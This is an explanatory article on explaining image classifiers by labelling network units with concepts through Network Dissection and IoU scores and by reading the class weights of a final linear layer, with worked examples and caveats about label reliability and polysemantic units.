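# Explaining Image Classifiers by Matching Units to Concepts and Reading Classifier Weights

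## What the method claims and what it needs

An image classifier is a program that assigns a picture to one of a fixed set of classes, such as "bedroom", "ski resort" or "terrier". Most modern classifiers are neural networks, which are long chains of simple arithmetic with millions of adjustable numbers. Training sets these numbers using a large collection of pictures whose classes are already known. The trained classifier can be very accurate, but the numbers aren't labelled with what they represent, and nobody can tell by inspecting them why a particular picture was classified as a bedroom.

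Matching units to concepts and reading classifier weights is one way to find a reason for an image classifier's decision. A network computes many intermediate values before it answers, and some of them track things people can name. One is high where the picture contains a bed, another where it contains snow. If the last step of the network is a weighted sum of such values, the weights show how much the "bed" value counts for or against "bedroom". A person can then describe the decision as a list of concepts for and against the answer.

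### From image to class score

Researchers developed the method on convolutional networks, which process an image in layers. Each layer slides a set of small filters over the previous layer's output, and each filter produces an activation map, a grid with one number for each position. A unit is one neuron or one convolutional channel (a filter together with its map). The unit's activation is its value on a given image, or at a given position in that image.

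*Deep Residual Learning for Image Recognition* (He, Zhang and colleagues, 2015) introduced ResNet-50, a 50-layer network that is a convenient example. It takes an image of 224 by 224 pixels, and its last convolutional layer has 2,048 units, each with a 7 by 7 map. Global average pooling then replaces each map with its average, reducing 100,352 numbers to 2,048, one per unit. This discards position, so a bed on the left of the image gives much the same pooled value as the same bed on the right.

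The pooling step comes from *Network In Network* (2013). That design fed the average of each map directly into the final output, so each map had to represent a whole class. ResNet-50 puts a linear classifier between the averages and the output, so its units can respond to things that several classes share.

A linear classifier scores each class by a weighted sum of activations plus a constant. Write $a_k(p)$ for the activation of unit $k$ at position $p$, and $a_k$ for its average over the 49 positions. The class score of class $c$ is then

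$$s_c = b_c + \sum_k w_{c,k}\, a_k$$

where $w_{c,k}$ is the class weight, the number by which the classifier multiplies unit $k$ when it scores class $c$, and $b_c$ is the constant. ResNet-50 distinguishes 1,000 classes, so this one layer holds 2,048,000 class weights. A positive weight means that activity in the unit raises the score, and a negative weight means that it lowers the score, since the activations in this network are never below zero.

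A last function, softmax, turns the class scores into probabilities. It raises the number $e$ to the power of each score and divides each result by the sum of all the results:

$$P_c = \frac{e^{s_c}}{\sum_d e^{s_d}}$$

Three classes with scores of 5, 3 and 1 get probabilities of about 0.87, 0.12 and 0.02. Scores of 15, 13 and 11 give the same probabilities, because only the differences between scores matter. The class with the highest score always has the highest probability, but each class's probability also depends on the scores of the other classes.

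*Leveraging Sparse Linear Layers for Debuggable Deep Networks* (Wong, Santurkar and Mądry, 2021) describes a network of this kind as a "deep feature extractor" followed by a linear "decision layer". The division is useful because the second part is much easier to follow than the first. The feature extractor turns pixels into 2,048 pooled activations through dozens of layers whose computations are hard to separate. The decision layer then computes each class score as a single weighted sum of those activations, which a person could check with a calculator.

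### The two links

An explanation such as "the network classified this image as a bedroom because of the bed" combines two claims: that a certain unit responds to beds, and that this unit's activity raises the score for "bedroom". Oikarinen, Yan and Weng (2025) draw the same distinction in general terms in *Evaluating Neuron Explanations*. They describe one function from the input to a unit's activation and another from that activation to the network's output. They argue that an ideal explanation of a unit should describe both, and that the two may need different explanations and tests.

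Researchers match units to concepts statistically. In this field, a concept is a visual property that people have a name for: an object, a part, a material, a texture, a colour or a scene. To find out which concept a unit responds to, researchers run the network on a probe dataset, a set of images in which people or another program have marked the concepts. They then give the unit the label that best fits its activations. The label summarises the unit's behaviour on those images, and it can fit well or badly.

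*Understanding the Role of Individual Units in a Deep Neural Network* (Bau, Zhu and colleagues, 2020) gives an example of how well a unit can match a concept. The network, VGG-16, had learned to sort photographs into 365 kinds of place, including airfields and hangars. Nobody had marked airplanes in its training photographs, yet "airplane" was the best match among 1,825 candidate concepts for unit 150 in the last convolutional layer. The overlap was modest, with an intersection over union (IoU) of 9.0%. IoU is the area where the unit is active and the concept is present, divided by the area where either holds. The researchers then used only a threshold on the unit's peak activation to pick out airplanes in photographs from ImageNet, a separate collection covering 1,000 kinds of object. The balanced accuracy was 85.6%, where guessing gives 50%. That is good evidence that the unit detects airplanes,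 but the error rate, averaged over the airplane and the other photographs, is still about one in seven, so "airplane unit" is a fair but approximate name.

Unlike the link from unit to concept, the link from unit to class doesn't have to be estimated, so it requires no probe dataset or human judgement. The score of class $c$ is a weighted sum of the pooled activations, so if the pooled activation of unit $k$ rises by one and the others stay fixed, the score changes by exactly $w_{c,k}$ on every image.

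This exactness requires the linear classifier to act directly on the labelled units. ResNet-50 meets this condition, but VGG-16 does not, because three fully connected layers (layers in which every value feeds into every value of the next) follow its last convolutional layer. How much a unit in that convolutional layer matters to a class depends on the other units' activations, and cannot be read from any single number in the network. Bau and colleagues measured the effect of such units by setting them to zero and checking how well the network still recognised each class.

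Neither link is much use alone. Without the weights, a reader may know that a network contains a good lamp detector but not whether any class score depends on it. Knowing that unit 1243 adds more than any other to the score for "hangar" explains little without a label for what the unit detects. Together, the links give an explanation people can understand, but it is only as reliable as the weaker link. If the "bed" unit actually responds to any wide, soft, horizontal surface, the explanation is wrong even though every number in it is correct.

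### Where the method came from

The method began with a surprising result about scene classifiers. In *Object Detectors Emerge in Deep Scene CNNs*, Zhou, Khosla and colleagues (2014) studied a convolutional network trained on 2.4 million photographs to distinguish 205 kinds of place. They took pictures that the network classified correctly and repeatedly deleted the segment whose removal lowered the correct score least, until the classification failed. The remaining segments approximated the minimum needed for a correct classification. They included the bed in 87% of bedroom pictures, the wall in 28% and a window in 21%, and a bookcase in 96% of bookstore pictures.

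This suggested that the network relied on objects, so the researchers looked for units that detected them. For each unit, crowd workers saw the 60 images that activated it most strongly, cropped to the responsible region, and wrote down what the images had in common. Although the training data contained no object labels, many units in the last convolutional stage were object detectors, including 15 for buildings and six that each detected a particular type of lamp.

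The number of units that detected each object class was only loosely related to how common the object was in scene photographs (a correlation of 0.54). It was much more closely related to how often the object was the most informative one for telling scenes apart (0.84). Training had apparently produced detectors for the objects that distinguish the scene classes, which is encouraging for explaining class scores in terms of objects. However, 115 of the 256 units in that stage did not detect objects, and the researchers could not rule out that the network also relied on textures or parts.

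Classifier weights became part of the method a year later, when Zhou, Khosla and colleagues (2015), in *Learning Deep Features for Discriminative Localization*, replaced the fully connected layers of several well-known networks with global average pooling and a single linear classifier. For VGGnet, the change slightly raised the share of ImageNet pictures whose top answer was wrong, from 31.2% to 33.4%. For the older AlexNet, the share rose from 42.6% to 51.1%, and adding two convolutional layers lowered it to 44.9%. Each unit now had one weight per class, so the researchers could rank units by their weight for a given class. The top-ranked units for "living room" detected sofas, tables and fireplaces, and those for "Lakeland terrier" detected dog faces and body fur. Units could now be linked to both concepts and classes, though a person still had to look at pictures to name each unit.

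In *Network Dissection*, Bau, Zhou and colleagues (2017) automated the naming of units. They merged five existing image collections into a probe dataset called Broden, with 1,197 concepts, most of them marked pixel by pixel, and used a program to compare every unit with every concept. They also tested an assumption the whole approach rests on, that single units are the right things to label. If almost any mixture of units matched some concept, the label on one particular unit would mean little. So they replaced the 256 units of AlexNet's last convolutional layer with 256 random mixtures of those units, using a rotation that loses no information. The number of distinct concepts with a match fell by 80%.

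Concepts line up with individual units far more than chance would produce, but classification doesn't require them to. In a follow-up by the same group, an AlexNet with its upper layers retrained on top of rotated units reached 51.7% accuracy, compared with 51.9% with the original units. A network can be about as accurate with hardly any units to label, so the method's suitability has to be checked for each network.

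Even where the method works, units match their concepts only loosely. The project page for *Network Dissection* displays thirty selected units from three networks, with labels such as "house", "dog" and "train" and IoU scores from 0.058 to 0.293. Part of the mismatch must arise because the activation maps are too coarse to trace the outline of a dog, and not because the units respond to the wrong thing, but it is not possible to tell from the scores alone how large that part is.

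The follow-up, *Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection* (2017) by Zhou, Bau and colleagues, first used labelled units to explain single predictions. The researchers trained a new linear classifier (a support vector machine) to recognise human actions from the pooled activations of a ResNet trained on scenes. For each image, they ranked the units by class weight times activation. The top units for a picture classified as "fishing" were labelled person, tree, river and water. For one classified as "gardening", they were labelled person, arm, plate and potted plant. The ranking also helped explain errors. In a gardening picture misclassified as "cutting vegetables", one of the top units had responded to the ground as if it were a table.

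"Plate" is an odd reason to classify a picture as gardening. The picture may have contained a plate, or the unit may respond to round, shallow things in general, with "plate" being the nearest word in Broden. The weights don't show which is true, because the doubt is about the unit's label. The weights also belonged to the newly fitted classifier, so the arithmetic was exact for that classifier's decisions but not for those of the original scene network.

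### The difference from a heatmap

Most people who have seen an explanation of an image classifier have seen a heatmap, a coloured overlay marking the regions of a picture that mattered most to the answer. *A Survey on Interpretability in Visual Recognition* (2025) describes heatmaps as the most common type of explanation that points to image regions. Bau and colleagues (2020) contrast heatmaps, which are meant to show which parts of an image a network uses, with labelling units, which is meant to show what the network detects.

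For a network that ends in pooling and a linear classifier, the two kinds of explanation are closely related. The 2015 paper by Zhou and colleagues introduced a heatmap, the class activation map, whose value at position $p$ is $\sum_k w_{c,k}\,a_k(p)$. The same terms make up the class score. An invented example with three units and four positions shows these terms. Each entry is the unit's class weight for "bedroom" times its activation at that position.

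| | Upper left | Upper right | Lower left | Lower right | Average over positions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Bed" unit | 0 | 0 | 8 | 8 | 4 |
| "Lamp" unit | 3 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| "Water" unit | 0 | −3 | 0 | 0 | −0.75 |
| Sum over units | 3 | −3 | 9 | 8 | 4.25 |

The bottom row is the heatmap, and the right-hand column is the list of concepts for and against the class. The four heatmap values average 4.25 and the three list entries add up to 4.25, which is the class score before the constant is added. The heatmap combines the units, so it shows that the lower left contributed 9 but not that 8 of that came from a bed. The list combines the positions, so it doesn't show where in the image each concept's contribution came from.

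How much the merging hides depends on the task. In bird classification, it hides nearly everything of interest. *From Attribution Maps to Human-Understandable Explanations through Concept Relevance Propagation* (2022) points out that heatmaps usually mark the head or upper body, whatever the species. The viewer must guess whether colour, texture or the shape of a part determined the prediction. However, a heatmap requires no probe dataset or vocabulary, and it has no concept labels that could be wrong.

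A heatmap applies to one image, whereas the assignment of concepts to units holds for the whole network, as *Concept Embedding Analysis* (2022) stresses. Wong and colleagues instead class unit labels with heatmaps as local explanations, because a label describes one neuron and not the decision process. Both descriptions seem right, since a label covers every image but only one unit. The class weights fill this gap because they cover all the units at once and are also the same for every image.

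## Label each unit with the concept it best matches

Reading ResNet-50's class weights requires names for 2,048 units. Network Dissection, an automatic naming method by Bau and colleagues, treats each unit as if it outlined one kind of thing in photographs. It compares the unit's outlines with outlines people have drawn and gives the unit the name of the concept that fits best.

### The Broden dataset

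The drawn outlines come from Broden, short for "broadly and densely labeled". Its concepts fall into six categories.

| Category | Concepts | Average images per concept |
|---|---|---|
| Scene | 468 | 38 |
| Object | 584 | 491 |
| Part | 234 | 854 |
| Material | 32 | 1,703 |
| Texture | 47 | 140 |
| Colour | 11 | 59,250 |

The counts add up to 1,376, more than the stated total of 1,197, presumably because some words belong to more than one category. Scene and texture labels cover whole images. A program gave every pixel one of eleven common colour names.

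To merge the five source collections, the researchers reduced every label to an English word, combined synonyms and ignored positions such as "left" and "top". They kept only concepts with at least ten images. A pixel can have several labels, so a pixel on the left front leg of a black cat counts as "cat", "leg" and "black", and a unit active there is a candidate for all three names.

### From activation map to label

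The procedure needs no training. For each unit $k$, it has six steps:

1. Run the network on every image $x$ in Broden and record the unit's activation map.
2. Find the threshold $T_k$ that the unit exceeds at 0.5% of all positions in all images, so that $P(a_k > T_k) = 0.005$.
3. Enlarge each map to the size of the labelled image by bilinear interpolation, which fills the gaps between grid points with weighted averages.
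4. Mark every pixel where the enlarged map reaches $T_k$. The result is a binary mask $M_k(x)$, in which each pixel is either active or not.
5. For every concept $c$, compare the mask with the area $L_c(x)$ that has the label, using the formula below.
6. Give the unit the name of the concept with the highest score, and count the unit as a detector if that score is above 0.04.

$$\mathrm{IoU}_{k,c} = \frac{\sum_x |M_k(x) \cap L_c(x)|}{\sum_x |M_k(x) \cup L_c(x)|}$$

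The bars stand for the number of pixels. Because the sums run over the whole dataset, a unit that outlines one bed perfectly but misses the others gets a low score. The sums leave out images that have no labels in the concept's category. An image from the texture collection has no outlined objects, so a unit's activity there is no evidence about whether it responds to beds.

The arithmetic is easy to follow with three invented images of 100 pixels each. (Here the unit is active on far more than 0.5% of the pixels, to keep the numbers whole.)

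| | Active | "Person" | Active and "person" | "Head" | Active and "head" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Image 1 | 12 | 40 | 10 | 8 | 6 |
| Image 2 | 6 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Image 3 | 0 | 30 | 0 | 6 | 0 |
| Total | 18 | 70 | 10 | 14 | 6 |

For "person", 10 pixels are in both areas and 18 + 70 − 10 = 78 are in at least one, so the IoU is 10/78, or 0.13. For "head", it is 6/(18 + 14 − 6) = 6/26, or 0.23. The unit is therefore labelled "head", even though more of its active pixels lie on people than on heads. "Person" has the lower IoU because the mask misses 60 of its 70 pixels, and missed pixels lower IoU as much as stray ones.

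"Head" is not a close fit either. Two-thirds of the active pixels are outside the head, and the unit misses the head completely in the third image. Yet an IoU of 0.23 would be high in a real network. Zhou and colleagues single out bus and airplane units in two networks as good detectors because their IoU is above 0.25.

### What "detector" means at an IoU of 0.04

The cutoff of 0.04 is low. When the mask and the concept cover equal areas, they reach a score of 0.04 by overlapping on only 7.7% of each area. A unit can therefore count as a lamp detector even if over 90% of its active area is not on lamps and over 90% of the lamp area doesn't activate it.

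The score is still well above what we would expect by chance for any one concept. If a mask covering 0.5% of the pixels were independent of a concept covering another 0.5%, the expected IoU would be about 0.0025, one-sixteenth of the cutoff. But the procedure picks the best of 1,197 concepts, so each unit has many opportunities to pass by luck.

Bau and colleagues chose the 0.04 cutoff to compare networks, not to identify reliable detectors. They found that other cutoffs changed the number of detectors in each network but not the ranking of the networks. Explaining a single decision is more demanding than comparing networks, because the explanation depends on one particular label being right. A unit that scores 0.05 for "bed" and one that scores 0.25 both count as "bed detectors", so an explanation that uses the labels should also give their scores.

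A unit may score low because its enlarged map is a few pixels out of place, since a unit doesn't always respond to the centre of the region it covers. A selective unit can also score low because the vocabulary has only a broader name for what it detects. Zhou and colleagues give the example of a unit for the legs of wooden stools, which would overlap only slightly with "chair".

### Why only the strongest activations count

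Setting the threshold separately for each unit makes units comparable even if one has activations up to 1 and another up to 50. It also gives every unit a mask, including units whose activations don't correspond to anything nameable.

The choice of 0.5% affects which labels units get. Zhou and colleagues varied the share from 0.25% to 4% on AlexNet. The procedure missed some objects when the share was below 0.5%, and it labelled more units with colours, textures and large regions when the share was higher. For example, at a higher share, "brown" was the best match for both a unit selective for paintings and a unit selective for horses.

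Part of this drift follows from how IoU is calculated. If the mask covers a share $m$ of the pixels and the concept covers a larger share $f$, the IoU cannot exceed $m/f$, which it reaches when the whole mask lies inside the concept. The eleven colours divide all the pixels among them, so an average colour covers about 9%. Its IoU cannot exceed about 0.055 when $m$ is 0.5%, or 0.44 when $m$ is 4%. A loose threshold therefore raises the low limit that a strict one puts on common concepts.

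Each setting gives only a partial description of the unit. The horse unit also responds to brown things, but less strongly than to horses. This matters for reading a classifier because the class weight multiplies every activation, not just the top 0.5%. On most images, a "horse" unit's contribution comes from activations that weren't used to choose its label.

### Masks from a segmentation model

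Hand-drawn outlines are expensive and limit the method to images that somebody has already labelled. In the 2020 version, Bau and colleagues replaced them with the output of a segmentation model, a network trained to assign concepts to pixels, which let them use the scene classifier's own validation photographs as the probe dataset. They also raised the share of active positions to 1%.

Most of the 1,825 concepts in this version are parts, including the top, bottom, left and right halves that the researchers added for each object class. In the last convolutional layer of VGG-16, 512 units matched 51 object classes, 22 parts, 12 materials and 8 colours with an IoU of at least 4%. Two convolutional layers earlier, units matched only 28 object classes but slightly more parts (25).

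The segmentation model makes many mistakes. Its mean IoU against human outlines was 23.4% for objects, 28.8% for parts and 54.2% for materials. A unit's score therefore measures how well it agrees with the segmentation model's predictions of where the airplanes are. If both networks mistake the same things for airplanes, the score will be too high, and if the segmentation model misses airplanes that the unit finds, it will be too low.

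Later evidence suggests that average scores don't depend much on whether the masks come from people or a model. La Rosa and Gilpin (2025), in *Open Vocabulary Compositional Explanations for Neuron Alignment*, labelled 512 units of a small ResNet trained on scenes, allowing logical formulas of up to three concepts as labels. They compared human masks with those of a segmentation model that accepts any list of words. For the strongest activations, the average IoU was 0.070 with human masks and 0.079 with the model's. For the weakest range, it was 0.219 with human masks and 0.212 with the model's. The model's masks are therefore a reasonable substitute, although similar averages don't guarantee that each unit received the same label. The higher scores for weak activations also suggest that IoU shouldn't be treated as a measure of how selective a unit is.

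### The airplane unit

Unit 150 of VGG-16, the airplane unit introduced earlier, shows that a unit with a modest IoU can still respond usefully. Photographs of airfields, hangars and other aviation scenes in its training set don't always contain an airplane, so the unit doesn't simply duplicate a training label. Bau and colleagues tested it on ImageNet, using airplane photographs from two classes, "airliner" and "warplane".

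The balanced accuracy of 85.6% looks much better than the IoU of 9.0% because one high value anywhere in the unit's map is enough to classify an image, while a high IoU requires the map to match the airplane's outline. The map can match that outline only coarsely because it has just 14 by 14 values, each covering a square of 16 by 16 pixels.

However, balanced accuracy gives equal weight to airplanes and everything else, even though airplanes make up only two of ImageNet's 1,000 classes. Suppose the unit had a 14.4% error rate on both groups. In a set with one image from each class, it would select about 1.7 of the 2 airplane images and about 144 of the 998 others, so only about one in 85 selected images would show an airplane. The name "airplane" describes what distinguishes the unit's behaviour, but when airplanes are this rare, a high activation is weak evidence that an image contains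 one.

### What people thought of the labels

Bau and colleagues checked their labels against human judgement on an AlexNet trained to recognise 205 kinds of place. They compared the labels with descriptions that crowd workers had written for the 2014 study of scene classifiers. Other raters first decided which of these descriptions were valid. For units with valid descriptions, raters then saw 15 images with the active patches highlighted and judged whether a phrase from either a person or Network Dissection described most of them.

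| Convolutional layer | Units with a valid human description | Raters accepted the human phrase | Raters accepted the Network Dissection label |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 57 of 96 | 82% | 37% |
| 2 | 126 of 256 | 76% | 56% |
| 3 | 247 of 384 | 83% | 54% |
| 4 | 258 of 384 | 82% | 59% |
| 5 | 194 of 256 | 91% | 71% |

The automatic labels improve with depth, which helps because the last convolutional layer feeds a linear classifier in networks such as ResNet-50. But the percentages exclude units that people could not describe. An acceptance rate of 71% among 194 units gives about 138 units with accepted labels, or 54% of the layer.

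How often people accept a label also depends on the type of concept. In the fifth layer, Zhou and colleagues report acceptance rates of 75% for object units and 39% for texture units, compared with 90% and 96% for human phrases. Some disagreements were about the level of description. People described one fourth-layer unit as responding to "horizontal lines", while Network Dissection labelled it "crosswalk". For another unit, human raters saw windows in the images, but the automatic label was the texture "chequered". In an explanation of a street scene, "crosswalk" would sound like a sensible reason and "horizontal lines" would not, even though the unit and its weight would be the same.

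### Why label single units and not mixtures

The class score depends on all the units together, so it isn't obvious that individual units should correspond to concepts. Bau and colleagues used a rotation experiment to test what was then the default assumption, that a random mixture of units would be just as interpretable as a single unit.

Rotating the units and the class weights together doesn't change the classifier's accuracy. Suppose a "bed" unit has an activation of 4, a "lamp" unit has an activation of 2, and their class weights are 3 and 1. The class score, ignoring the constant, is 3 × 4 + 1 × 2 = 14. A rotation by 45 degrees replaces the two units with the mixtures $(4+2)/\sqrt{2} \approx 4.24$ and $(2-4)/\sqrt{2} \approx -1.41$. Rotating the weights in the same way gives 2.83 and −1.41. The new score is 2.83 × 4.24 + (−1.41) × (−1.41), which is again 14. But the first new unit responds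 to both beds and lamps, and the second measures the difference between them, so neither has a simple name.

Bau and colleagues found that rotating AlexNet's units reduced the number of matched concepts by 80%, which contradicts the default assumption. Partial rotations produced smaller losses, which grew with the size of the rotation. Zhou and colleagues repeated the full rotation ten times on networks trained on scenes and on objects, and both kinds of network lost many of their matches.

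Even without an artificial rotation, a network can become less interpretable without becoming less accurate. Adding batch normalisation, a standard technique that rescales activations during training, slightly raised AlexNet's accuracy but markedly reduced the number of interpretable units. The researchers suspect that batch normalisation makes it easier for a network's units to rotate during training.

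A handful of top images can make a poor label look right. In one visual comparison, a rotated mixture seemed to be a good head detector, judging by the images that activated it most, but its IoU over the whole dataset was lower than that of the best single unit.

A likely reason units are special is that a network applies its nonlinear function to each unit separately. ReLU, the common choice, replaces negative values with zero, so the direction of a single unit is not equivalent to a direction that mixes several units. *Tracing the origins of privileged axes in artificial neural networks* tests whether such constraints make certain directions better for the task.

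Zhou and Klindt (2026), in *Complete or Sparse*, prove a version of this idea for an idealised classifier. Each unit ends up encoding one underlying variable if neither activations nor variables can be negative, training favours low total activity, and there are exactly as many units as variables. In their simulations, networks whose activations could be negative recovered the same information, but spread it across units that each mixed several variables. Alignment between units and variables also became much worse when the variables could be negative. The proof shows how nameable units could arise, but doesn't guarantee them in any real network.

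Khosla, Srivastava and colleagues (2025), in *Privileged representational axes in biological and artificial neural networks*, found consistent directions across networks with different architectures and training objectives, and between networks and brains. This is evidence that the directions are not an accident of one training run.

### Vision transformers

Bau and colleagues developed and tested Network Dissection on convolutional networks designed before 2018. Many current classifiers are vision transformers, which divide an image into patches and can combine information from all of them in every layer. Researchers can label neurons in these models too, but there is weaker evidence that single neurons are the right units to label.

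In *From Colors to Classes*, Dorszewski, Tětková and colleagues (2025) labelled neurons in all 12 layers of four vision transformers. They used CLIP-Dissect, which doesn't need outlines. It uses CLIP, a model that scores how well a text fits an image, to choose the word that best fits the images that most activate a neuron. The candidates were 20,000 common English words, and the probe dataset combined Broden with 50,000 ImageNet photographs.

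Colours dominated the first layer, where 19 neurons of one network were labelled "green". Objects, animals and plants became common in later layers, and ResNet-50 showed much the same progression. The study kept only labels that scored above the average for their layer, which left around 310 to 330 of the 768 neurons with a label. Because this cutoff shifts with each layer's scores, the count is a poor measure of how many neurons have a good label.

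Some individual matches are strong. *LINE* (2026), which uses a language model to find labels in several rounds, shows neurons from the transformer ViT-B/16 labeled "white stork", "badger" and "grand piano", with AUC scores of 0.98, 0.97 and 0.93. AUC is the probability that a neuron is more active on a random image with the concept than on a random one without it, so guessing gives 0.5. These are selected examples, and AUC doesn't test whether the neuron responds to the right part of the image.

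Broader samples of neurons give less favourable results. In *Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model* (2025), raters judged randomly chosen neurons alongside features from a sparse autoencoder, a second network that re-expresses the neurons' activity as a larger set of values, only a few of which are active at once. The raters, who did not know which was which, found the features more interpretable than the neurons in every layer. Sixteen people without expertise in the field agreed. *Into the Rabbit Hull* (2025) similarly concludes that concepts in the transformer DINO are "distributed rather than neuron-aligned".

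Despite these findings, some transformer neurons probably do track something real. Zhou and Klindt scored the interpretability of individual units in VGG-19, ResNet-50 and two vision transformers. In all twelve comparisons between pairs of networks, more interpretable units tended to have closer counterparts in the other network. Still, a label on an arbitrary transformer neuron deserves more suspicion than a label on a unit in the last layer of a convolutional scene classifier.

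The matching procedure also works on mixtures of units, since any mixture produces an activation map. *Learning Encoding-Decoding Direction Pairs to Unveil Concepts of Influence* (2025) applies Network Dissection, with the original cutoff of 0.04, to 512 learned mixtures in a small ResNet. Of these, 407 passed the cutoff, and they matched 269 different concepts.

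## Describe units that match no single concept

Even the best single word for a unit can describe it poorly. The unit may respond to several things, or to something narrower than any concept in the vocabulary. Researchers have therefore tried longer descriptions, first logical formulas and later weighted sums and free text.

### Logical formulas

*Compositional Explanations of Neurons* (Mu and Andreas, 2020) extended Network Dissection by allowing logical formulas as labels, such as "(water OR river) AND NOT blue". A formula covers an area of the image, just as a single concept does. OR merges two areas, AND keeps only their overlap, and AND NOT removes one area from another. The IoU between the formula's area and the unit's mask measures how well the label fits.

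The unit from the earlier worked example has 18 active pixels. Six of them lie on heads, which cover 14 pixels, so the IoU for "head" is 0.23. If another six lie on a lamp that covers 16 pixels, the IoU for "lamp" is 6/28, or 0.21. The formula "head OR lamp" then covers 30 pixels, of which 12 are active, so its IoU is 12/(18 + 30 − 12) = 12/36, or 0.33.

Mu and Andreas used 1,105 concepts, which allow more than ten billion formulas of length three. They used beam search instead of trying them all. Beam search keeps the ten best formulas, extends each by one concept in every possible way, and again keeps the ten best results. The search stops at a chosen maximum length.

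They applied it to the 512 units in the last convolutional layer of a ResNet-18 trained to classify scenes. ResNet-18 is a smaller relative of ResNet-50. The mean IoU was 0.059 with single concepts and 0.099 with formulas of up to ten concepts. Longer formulas brought little further improvement.

Unit 106 shows how a longer formula can describe a unit better. Its best single label was "bullring", with an IoU of 0.05. A formula of three concepts reached 0.12 and one of ten reached 0.17. The longest formula included baseball fields, tennis courts, badminton courts and volleyball courts, but excluded football fields. The unit seems to detect sports fields in general. It would therefore be sensible for the unit to raise the score for a baseball stadium, but the label "bullring" would make this look absurd.

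Formulas also separate units that share a single-concept label. "Pool table" was the best single concept for 15 units and "bed" for ten. Only 42% of single-concept labels belonged to just one unit, compared with 97% of formulas of up to three concepts. However, units that behave in much the same way can still have formulas that differ in a minor term.

A higher IoU doesn't always mean a better description. La Rosa, Gilpin and Capobianco (2023), in *Towards a fuller understanding of neurons with Clustered Compositional Explanations*, warn that lengthening a formula can raise its IoU artificially. The arithmetic shows how. Let $I$ be the number of active pixels the formula covers and $U$ the number of pixels in the union. Adding a separate concept with OR brings in $i$ active and $e$ inactive pixels, and the IoU rises if

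$$\frac{I+i}{U+e} > \frac{I}{U}, \quad\text{which means}\quad \frac{i}{e} > \frac{I}{U}$$

At an IoU of 0.05, adding a concept improves the score even if the unit is active on only 5% of the concept's pixels. That is ten times the 0.5% expected by chance, so the addition probably reflects a real tendency. But the formula then includes a concept that mostly fails to activate the unit strongly.

### How many units are polysemantic

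To see whether the formulas made sense, Mu and Andreas inspected 128 randomly chosen units and their formulas of up to ten concepts. They judged that 88 units (69%) had learned a meaningful combination. The other 40 (31%) were polysemantic, meaning they responded to at least some unrelated concepts.

| What the formula described | Units | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Things with related names | 50 | Towers, or bathrooms |
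| Things that look alike but have unrelated names | 28 | "Cradle OR autobus OR fire escape" |
| A narrower version of a concept | 10 | "(Water OR river) AND NOT blue" |
| At least some unrelated things | 40 | |

Cradles, buses and fire escapes all have vertical rails, but "vertical rails" wasn't in the vocabulary, so a person had to notice the resemblance. Someone who missed it would have called the unit polysemantic. The 31% therefore depends partly on how well the inspectors spotted what the listed objects had in common.

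Both kinds of unit affect how we should read class weights. One unit that contributed strongly to "swimming hole" detected water that wasn't blue, and the label "water" would have left out that detail. When the researchers coloured the water blue, the prediction changed to "grotto". A unit that contributed to "clean room" also detected ice and igloos, so its activity could raise the score for "clean room" in a picture of an igloo.

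### Formulas for weaker activations

These formulas describe only the strongest 0.5% of a unit's activations. La Rosa and colleagues extended the method to the rest. They clustered each unit's non-zero activations into five ranges, then searched for the best formula of up to three concepts for each range. To make the search faster, they estimated the highest IoU each formula could have and skipped those that couldn't be the best. For the strongest activations, this reduced the average number of formulas to score per unit from 39,656 to 129, and the time from over an hour to under two minutes.

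The results for a ResNet-18 trained on scenes are below. A label is "default" if the search also produces it for an untrained network.

| Activation range | Mean IoU | Units with a default label |
|---|---|---|
| Lowest | 0.27 | 93% |
| Second | 0.15 | 37% |
| Middle | 0.12 | 1% |
| Fourth | 0.10 | 0% |
| Highest | 0.09 | 0% |

Default labels are mostly lists of colours, such as "black OR blue OR grey". They get high IoU scores because both the lowest range and common colours cover much of each image, so a high IoU doesn't show that a unit is selective.

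Above the lowest range, many units become more specific as their activation rises. Weak activations may match buildings or sky, while stronger ones match a particular object within that setting. Unit 455, for example, responded to streets in increasingly specific contexts. Other units matched unrelated concepts in different ranges. The labels for unit 368, for instance, included windmills, closets and amusement parks.

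La Rosa and colleagues inspected 128 units and judged about 85% to be polysemantic across the full range of activations, compared with 31% for the strongest activations. But the full-range standard was stricter, because one unrelated label among the five ranges was enough to count a unit as polysemantic. They describe the judgement as subjective and the 85% as only an indication.

### Whether a better search would help

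Beam search can miss the best formula because it never returns to options it has discarded. *Guaranteed Optimal Compositional Explanations for Neurons* (La Rosa and Gilpin, 2025) presents a search that is guaranteed to find the formula with the highest IoU up to a given length. For every partial formula, the search calculates an upper limit on the IoU that any extension could reach. It explores the most promising formulas first and drops those whose upper limit is below a score that another formula is sure to reach.

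When concepts could overlap, beam search returned a different formula from the optimal search for 9% of units in ResNet-18, 23% in AlexNet and 39% in DenseNet-161. For these units, the optimal search improved mean IoU only slightly, for example from 0.073 to 0.077 in ResNet-18 and from 0.039 to 0.041 in DenseNet-161. It took about 96 minutes per unit, compared with two minutes for an efficient beam search.

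A few of the differences affect a label's meaning more than its score. Beam search labelled one unit "(ball pit OR flower) AND NOT dining room", which suggests that the unit ignores ball pits in dining rooms, but the probe dataset has no examples of these to support that reading. The optimal search returned "(flower AND NOT dining room) OR ball pit", which has the same IoU but applies the exception only to flowers, where the dataset can test it.

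The best possible formulas scored only slightly higher, so the search isn't the main reason for poor fits. More likely causes are the vocabulary, the short formulas and the division of activations into "active" and "inactive".

### Why weak activations matter to the class score

Oikarinen and Weng (2024), in *Linear Explanations for Individual Neurons*, measured how much of a unit's effect comes from the images that activate it most. They set each unit in ResNet-50 to zero, one at a time, and recorded the combined change in accuracy and loss on every image in the ImageNet validation set. Loss falls as the network gives the correct class a higher probability. If every image contributed equally, the 10% of images that activate a unit most would account for 10% of its effect.

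| Images that activate the unit most | Share of its effect, last convolutional stage | Share of its effect, all stages measured |
|---|---|---|
| Top 0.03% (15 images) | 0.3% | 0.3% |
| Top 0.2% (100 images) | 2.0% | 1.5% |
| Top 2% | 13.6% | 10.2% |
| Top 10% | 39.4% | 31.4% |
| Top 50% | 84.6% | 77.5% |

In the last stage, each of the top 100 images has about ten times as much effect as an average image, yet together they account for only 2% of the total effect. This total adds up the sizes of the changes regardless of direction, so it may include many small changes that would cancel out. Even so, a label based on 100 images ignores most of what the unit does.

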